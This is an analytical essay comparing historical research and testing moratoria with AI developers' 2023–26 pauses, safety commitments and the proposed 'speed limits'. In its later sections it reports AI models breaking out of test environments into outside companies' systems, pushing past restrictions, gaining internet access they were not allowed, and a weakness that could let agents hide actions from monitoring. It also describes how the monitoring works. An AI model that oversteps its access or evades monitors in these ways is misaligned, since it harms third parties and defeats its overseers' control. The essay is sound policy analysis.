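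The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections that had defeated the earlier talks. It banned atmospheric tests, which countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

The failed moratorium probably helped to produce this result. Negotiators had spent years finding out which tests they could monitor, and two days after the first Soviet explosion in 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban limited to tests that produced fallout. But the National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified documents, attributes both the end of the moratorium and the shape of the treaty to pressure for more testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments. No one can know whether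 a treaty would have come sooner or later without the moratorium.

To win military support for the treaty, Kennedy's administration promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly. The Air Force kept special aircraft for this purpose, and laboratory staff took part in regular exercises. The programme lost its funding as a return to such tests became less likely, and it ended in 1975. By 1978 Carter's administration had decided that any complete test ban should have a limited term and allow very small explosions, partly so that the laboratories would remain able to test. Other countries would have seen these provisions as a sign that the United States might leave.

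### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, mainly to see whether the United States would accept his invitation to do the same. He planned to resume at the end of the year if it refused. The United States declined, and a White House spokesman said it needed tests because of rapid Soviet gains in nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. The spokesman also demanded on-site measurement of Soviet tests.

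Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of March 1986, and then until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet government said it was no longer bound by the halt, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium* reported. But it did not resume testing. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the halt to August, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, and in August he extended it to 1 January 1987. Analysts at FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was mainly appealing to Western critics of President Ronald Reagan's refusal to join.

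The halt may have put the Soviet Union at little disadvantage at first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, a British newsletter reported a NATO view that the Soviet Union had already finished the tests it needed for two new missiles. The disadvantage grew as the United States kept testing. On 8 December 1986, five senior officials told the Communist Party's Central Committee in a secret memorandum that further restraint might harm Soviet security, since the United States had carried out 23 tests during the halt (*Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, Wilson Center, 1986).

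Soviet officials planned to resume nuclear tests in a way that would keep the goodwill the moratorium had earned. They proposed to wait for the first American test of 1987, to test about as often as before the moratorium, and to offer to stop again whenever the United States did. They timed the announcement for the end of the week, when Western media covered world events most fully. The public statement that followed warned of "grave damage" to Soviet security if the situation continued (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

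The United States tested again in early February 1987. The Soviet Union ordered American scientists monitoring its main test site to switch off their equipment, according to Papers Past's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. It set off its first explosion since the moratorium on 26 February and had conducted 16 tests by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That month the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing by December.

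This ending was more orderly than the one in 1961. The Soviet government had announced what would end its moratorium, waited for it to happen, and knew by then that the United States would not join. It had refrained from testing for almost 19 months, during which it counted 26 American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987). A rival's progress therefore does not always end a pause quickly. But the Soviet Union already had a huge arsenal, so another American test changed the balance very little, and Gorbachev gained political credit while he waited.

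### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American molecular biologists asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different sources. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, into bacteria that might infect people.

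Berg and his colleagues set no end date. They asked scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the new organisms from spreading. They also proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to write guidelines.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the original request.

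By then, the scientists had worked out how to contain the new organisms well enough to study them, but nobody had measured how dangerous they were. Once work resumed, the scientists found less danger than they had feared, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years. The pause delayed experiments, and some scientists later thought it had been an overreaction, including James Watson, who had signed the original letter.

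Laboratories competed fiercely, but most relied on the same few funders and journals, so a team that ignored the pause might have had trouble getting grants or publishing its results. Competition soon put pressure on the guidelines. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material afterwards. Commercial stakes in biotechnology were rising, and a voluntary pause might have been harder to keep if scientists had started it three years later.

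### H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to leave out details that others might use to make the virus.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of experiment. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and for governments to discuss how to handle the risks. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer pause. The advisory board then changed its mind about publication, and both papers appeared by June.

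The researchers ended the halt on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, more than six times the announced length. They said some countries had now settled their rules. Teams in the United States or with American funding waited until the American government issued its funding rules in February. The pause delayed their work by about a year. The signatories included the leaders of the main laboratories, so few rivals could overtake them.

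By the time the pause ended, officials had set rules for reviewing such research, but scientists still disagreed about whether the most dangerous experiments were worth doing.

### Gain-of-function research since 2014

The dispute returned after several accidents at American government laboratories. On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. The halt was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. It affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. Privately funded laboratories and laboratories abroad that did not use American money could continue.

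The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years. Under the new framework, a panel of officials reviewed the most dangerous proposals before the government funded them. The risk assessment had found little reliable evidence about how likely accidents were, so here too the government adopted a review procedure while much of the scientific question was still open.

In 2024 the government issued a broader policy to replace that framework, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded gain-of-function research and a different policy within 120 days. The White House said the suspension would last until it had a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy",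 quoted in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late, according to the NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned much of the 2025 suspension into a ban with no end date. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, if the outcome could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can receive money only after an independent panel finds that they fall outside the ban. The suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. About 40 projects are still on hold,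 roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Supporters and critics of the ban disagree about the value of this research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed it, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and notes that it covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter oversight, told a Chinese magazine, in an article that 虎嗅网 republished, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

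Researchers who accept a pause "until rules are ready" risk having the new rules prohibit the work they paused. Both pauses had this kind of ending condition, but the 2017 rules let work resume, while the 2026 rules, written by a different government, prohibited much of it.

### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to fully assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and then consider new limits. Scientists had to find out how many whales there were and how many could be caught safely.

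The International Whaling Commission's scientists completed a method for calculating safe catches in the early 1990s. In 1993 the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission had not adopted the method. The commission accepted it in principle the next year, but its members never agreed on the inspection rules that had to accompany it. Many members had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, so better evidence about safe catches could not change their minds.

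The voting rules also favour the moratorium. Raising the limit above zero takes a three-quarters majority, so the ban continues when members disagree. If the ban had included a sunset clause, it would have expired unless members agreed to renew it.

Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed commercial whaling despite the International Whaling Commission's ban. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed in 1993, and Iceland followed in 2006. Japan killed whales under an exemption for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. The renewed hunting cost the other members little, because most had no whaling industry to lose business. Whaling communities paid most of the cost of the ban, while several whale populations grew.

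### Amazon and police face recognition

On 10 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition, its face recognition software, for one year. Researchers had found that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and civil rights groups feared wrongful arrests. Amazon said the year might give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. It still allowed some uses, such as finding missing children.

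Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its halt on police use of Rekognition until further notice. Its later terms ban police departments from using the software to compare faces in criminal investigations, but exempt searches for missing people. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the ban, its last clear public confirmation of the ban's status, and that the software has many features unrelated to faces.

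Amazon's halt on selling face recognition software to police probably cost it little, since few departments were using the software. Competitors such as Clearview AI kept selling to police. Amazon had tied the end of its halt to a law that lawmakers had no duty to pass, and resuming sales without one would have brought back the criticism that led to the halt.

Whaling countries and police departments have reason to distrust the next promise that a measure will be temporary. Opponents may therefore fight a one-year pause as hard as a permanent ban, especially if its supporters can extend it without a new vote.

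### What separates the outcomes

| Pause and who stopped | Planned length | Actual length | Question | Main cost | Did rivals go on? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958: United States, Britain, Soviet Union | One year | 34 months | Can inspectors verify a test ban? | Lost readiness, untested weapons | France tested, and the Soviet Union prepared in secret | Soviet tests resumed, and a partial treaty followed in 1963 |
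| Nuclear tests, 1985: Soviet Union | Five months | Almost 19 months | Will the United States join? | Delayed weapons tests | Yes | Soviet tests resumed on announced terms |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974: biologists | Until they understood or could contain the hazards | Almost two years to full rules | How can laboratories contain the organisms? | Delayed experiments | No major group openly did | NIH guidelines |
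| H5N1 transmission, 2012: flu researchers | 60 days | About one year | How should governments oversee the work? | A year of research | Few could | National rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014: US government funding | Until a new policy | Just over three years | Which experiments justify the risk? | Delays to 21 projects, ten later exempted | Work without US federal money could continue | A review framework, then a new suspension in 2025 and a ban in 2026 |
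| Commercial whaling, 1986: whaling commission members | Review by 1990 | Still in force | How many whales can people safely catch? | Lost income for whalers | Norway, Iceland and Japan | None; some countries opted out or left |
| Police face recognition, 2020: Amazon | One year | Still in force in January 2024 | Will Congress pass rules? | Some police sales | Yes | No end date |

Whether a pause lasts seems to depend on how much the people who decide on it stand to lose while someone else continues. The whaling and face recognition restraints lasted even though capable rivals continued. The members that kept whaling limits at zero lost almost nothing when Norway hunted, and Amazon could do without police customers. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, each government believed that the other's tests could weaken its own security.

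High stakes can either support a pause or undermine it. Fear of a laboratory-made epidemic helped biologists agree to a pause, while fear of military weakness pushed the nuclear powers to resume testing. A pause in frontier AI development could involve both fears, and none of these cases shows which would be stronger.

Having an answerable question helped most when someone had the authority to act on the answer. The biologists could ask what precautions to take, and the NIH could require them in its grants. Scientists also answered the whaling commission's question about safe catches, but too few members wanted to use the answer. No one had authority over both the United States and the Soviet Union. The biology pauses had both a common funder and weaker outside competition, so we cannot tell from these cases which mattered more. A pause under one national regulator would be more like the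 biology pauses than an agreement between the United States and China would.

All four pauses with a fixed term ran well past it, and the shortest lasted almost three times as long as planned. This counts against the view that restraint vanishes at the first sign of competition, and also against supporters' promises that a pause will end on time. But historians and journalists pay more attention to pauses that drag on or end dramatically. A company that stopped work for two months, fixed a fault and restarted on schedule may have left no public record.

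The seven cases are not independent either, because the argument over H5N1 led to the 2014 funding pause, and Soviet and American officials in the 1980s remembered 1961. One more case can change the pattern. In 1992 Congress halted American nuclear testing for nine months, and successive presidents maintained the halt for decades, although China and France kept testing until 1996. The Soviet Union had collapsed by 1992, and Russia had stopped testing too, which may explain the difference. Nobody can use so few examples, chosen because people already knew how they ended, to calculate how likely an AI pause is to collapse.

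## Pauses by AI developers from 2023 to 2026

AI developers promised to pause long before any of them stopped work. Anthropic published a detailed promise in 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026. Starting that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI halted parts of their work anyway, usually because their models had gained access to systems they were not supposed to reach.

### Promises on paper

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do, and set security and deployment requirements for each level. It promised that if its models advanced faster than it could meet those requirements, it would stop training stronger ones until it had caught up. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless state about to cause a catastrophe with its own AI. In a 2024 revision, Anthropic added that it might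 lower its requirements if another developer passed the same danger point without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses".

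Anthropic's argument is serious, but the new condition leaves little of the pledge. The top American developers are usually between a few weeks and four months apart, so a company could nearly always say its lead is too small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms with small leads are more willing to slow down, so the condition would be backwards. Anthropic seems to have had in mind a rival that never stops, and a large lead does make a pause safer against such a rival.

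The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, also has an escape clause. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce publicly that it is loosening the requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would make it harder to loosen the requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

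In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a way to slow AI development, again with conditions about rivals. The leading laboratories would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Along with the request, Anthropic disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

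### OpenAI's summer halts

In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. The model often kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI cut off access to it, wrote new evaluations based on what had happened, and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before bringing the model back on a restricted basis, according to IT Brief UK.

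That month OpenAI models also broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case which workloads could restart. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

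OpenAI disclosed the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI was using them to check its safeguards and see how its models behaved before going ahead with the large run. These smaller runs and evaluations resemble the small-scale trials that Gans recommends in place of a pause.

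Much of OpenAI's work in those weeks was security engineering. It strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code and cut riskier work off from the internet. It also found that it had been monitoring too little. Before the incident, its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered all training and inference with tools. It now requires monitoring for every RL run and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

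Under the new arrangement, simple detectors check every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This amounts to a very small conditional pause, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI set no comparable rule for its largest run, where it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" but did not say how much.

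OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing power it covers, and says it won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the number of chips is fixed, about a sixth of those involved have to do monitoring instead of research, which over a year is like losing 61 days of the monitored work. After 84 days, more work would be lost to monitoring than to a 14-day pause of the same workload. The pause may therefore have slowed OpenAI's research less than the rest of what it did in August. The company gave no total, but said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

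### Astra's release and the September halt

On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. It had just classed Astra as its first model at the critical level for cyber capabilities, and it restricted access to the most powerful of those capabilities. OpenAI was therefore preparing a launch in the same weeks that it was judging whether its safeguards were good enough to resume training, and it made both decisions itself.

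On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that involved tools. It resumed RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. On 23 October it published an account called *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

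During the pause, OpenAI tested whether teams of AI agents could get out of its research systems, and they could. According to the passages that The Tribune quotes, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI repaired them, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool, and that its developers have since released corrected versions. Brotli is widely used, so the repair also benefited companies that had no part in the pause.

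This is about as much as anyone could hope to learn in 11 days. The question was narrow, OpenAI could test it on systems it already had, and the bad results led to repairs. The evidence for restarting is weaker. OpenAI said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That wording doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used it.

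OpenAI ran the tests, made the repairs and decided that they were enough. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

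OpenAI said in a 30 November essay that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company has an interest in making its restraint look expensive, particularly while asking rivals to accept common standards. The cost was probably still real, at about $0.56 billion in the earlier example of an 11-day stop.

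During the September halt, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority. The option-value case for a pause depends on developers acting on such results, as OpenAI did here, at least temporarily.

### Anthropic's halts

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei has claimed that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models.

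The Next Web reported that when OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Yet on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Both statements can be true if Anthropic stopped only particular activities and continued the rest at its usual speed.

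Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced on 30 November, is different because no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off the start by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It will postpone the start again if necessary. The delay runs from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

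Anthropic says it has so far used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, set up locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and move dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, with more than 100 others to follow. The number of issues means little unless we know how serious they were. The staff moves are a better sign, because Gan's results suggest that a delay helps most when people and computing power move to safety work.

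Some critics think Anthropic used restraint as an excuse for running late. Freedom Bunker quotes a social media user who says that the company missed its schedule by six weeks and presented this as a moral choice. Outsiders can't rule that out. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and said the delay was a way to strengthen protection against theft of its weights. A company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors in a prospectus. Anthropic did not invent the explanation for the November essay, though a project that was already running late would have been easier to postpone.

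Rivals kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI on 4 November. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers have not yet noticed the delay. They would notice it in 2027, when the model Anthropic has not started training would arrive late.

### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

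In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to favour slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people much, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, so even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the worked example, Amodei thinks q was close to zero in 2023 and is now high. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late.

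Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan requires more from rivals at each step. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei wants all this without the companies losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead.

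The step Anthropic took alone does not slow AI development. It could help keep a later slowdown from collapsing, because a developer that trusts the evaluators' reports on its rivals has less reason to act on rumours.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the company in front, which is a good reason to want someone else to write the rules. It does not rebut the argument about what researchers could do with the time.

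In the November essay, Amodei asks Congress for binding rules, which partly meets Karpf's objection. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside each company. The rules would also limit how quickly developers could use new models to build their successors, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

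Amodei still rejects a general pause, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He made this promise to pause nine months after the company dropped its written one. The new promise is much vaguer, since it depends on what Anthropic believes and includes no test for when the condition has been met.

### The proposed speed limit

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on stronger models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Amodei says the 14-day wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’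 on AI* (2026).

A wait of this kind costs less than a pause of the same length, because the company can go on doing research with its previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the progress lost to each wait is roughly

days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
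| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule delays research only slightly while AI's contribution is modest, and more as self-improvement speeds up. Amodei intends this effect, and compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI's own work accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. On that estimate, AI's work would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If five successive models contributed equally to that gain, each sped up research by about 12 percent, and a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back about a day and a half.

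Olle Häggström had already criticised the September essay for proposing to slow down where he thinks AI companies need to stop, and he finds the offer almost too small to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Even at twice the research speed, the company would lose only 42 days of progress, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

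Häggström's criticism is right about the 14 days but applies much less to the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the waits would lose six to nine months of progress, and if the speed-up were much greater, the loss would approach the full 12 to 18 months. A 90-day wait could also still be running when the next model is released. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its 5.2 models on 9 November, 48 days apart. A company that kept releasing models that often under a 90-day rule would always be doing its capabilities research with a model one or two generations old.

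How well the rule works would depend on which models it covers and how it defines safety research. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, a follower that matches the leader would not have to wait, and the leader would lose some of its lead with each new model. The exemption for safety research also needs a clear boundary. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too, so a company could relabel some of its capabilities research as safety work. If companies applied the exemption honestly, it would be valuable, because safety researchers would have each new model to themselves for two or three months.

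The rule would bind only American companies. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese developers would gain some ground unless their own research slowed too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, raised a different objection, telling his followers that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control the brake.

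OpenAI proposed another kind of limit on the same day. Its executives want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit reports that they suggest setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. At the first threshold, the question would be whether people can still monitor the model. Each threshold would act as a conditional pause for any developer that reached it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity results over time, which would let rivals see part of its progress directly.

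### The "race to the top"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, criticises the strategy behind both of Amodei's essays. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its careful practices attract staff and customers, and other companies copy them. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies often become interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

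Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that rivals copy the racing along with the safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify more racing. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still get others to raise their standards, which weakens the case for staying in front. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, and he agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm and that states should be allowed to go further than federal law.

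The halts of 2026 give some support to both views. Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit outside evaluators within days of each other in September, which suggests that such practices are spreading. But Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC that the company had called "for pacing, not pausing".

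Other critics want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI rather than pacing or a temporary pause. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one. Voluntary pauses have not satisfied the people most worried about AI, and some of them now treat these pauses as a reason to ask for stronger restrictions.

### How much rivalry the halts had to withstand

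| Developer and date | What prompted the halt | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws | Public release | About two months, until a similar model came out |
| OpenAI, by July | A model that kept trying to get round restrictions | Access to that model | Until OpenAI had rebuilt parts of its monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber skills | RL training on the latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
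| OpenAI, August | The same | Largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped the October date |
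| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves |

In every case the developer chose what to stop and when to resume. Nobody else could have forced it to wait longer, and no rival had agreed to stop with it. OpenAI halted in August while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down and Meta was speeding up. This is weak evidence against the view that a developer drops its restraint at the first sign of competition. But the halt lasted two weeks, a small part of even a two-month lead, so OpenAI was not risking much.

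The incidents also gave the companies selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose models have just broken into other companies' systems has to think about lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, so repairing its security may be good business whatever its rivals do. Developers would not have the same commercial reasons for a pause that mainly protects the public at the expense of shareholders.

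The completed training halts provide little evidence about how long a pause would last under pressure. Suppose they total three months and none ended early because of pressure. The chance of such a record would be 86 percent if the risk of abandonment were 5 percent a month, and 34 percent if it were 30 percent a month. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about five to two. A six-month pause would have a 74 percent chance of lasting at the lower rate, but only a 12 percent chance at the higher one. This rough calculation also assumes that the companies resumed because their safeguards were ready, which for most of the halts only the companies themselves have confirmed.

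Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closer to testing whether restraint holds under pressure. It is longer than OpenAI's training halts, was not forced by an incident, and delays the model Anthropic will need to compete in 2027. By mid-January, the last of Google's Gemini 4 releases will have been on the market for about two months. If Anthropic starts training then, outsiders will need to know whether it had finished securing the weights or had decided it could not wait any longer. The evaluators who have begun working inside the company may be able to tell them.
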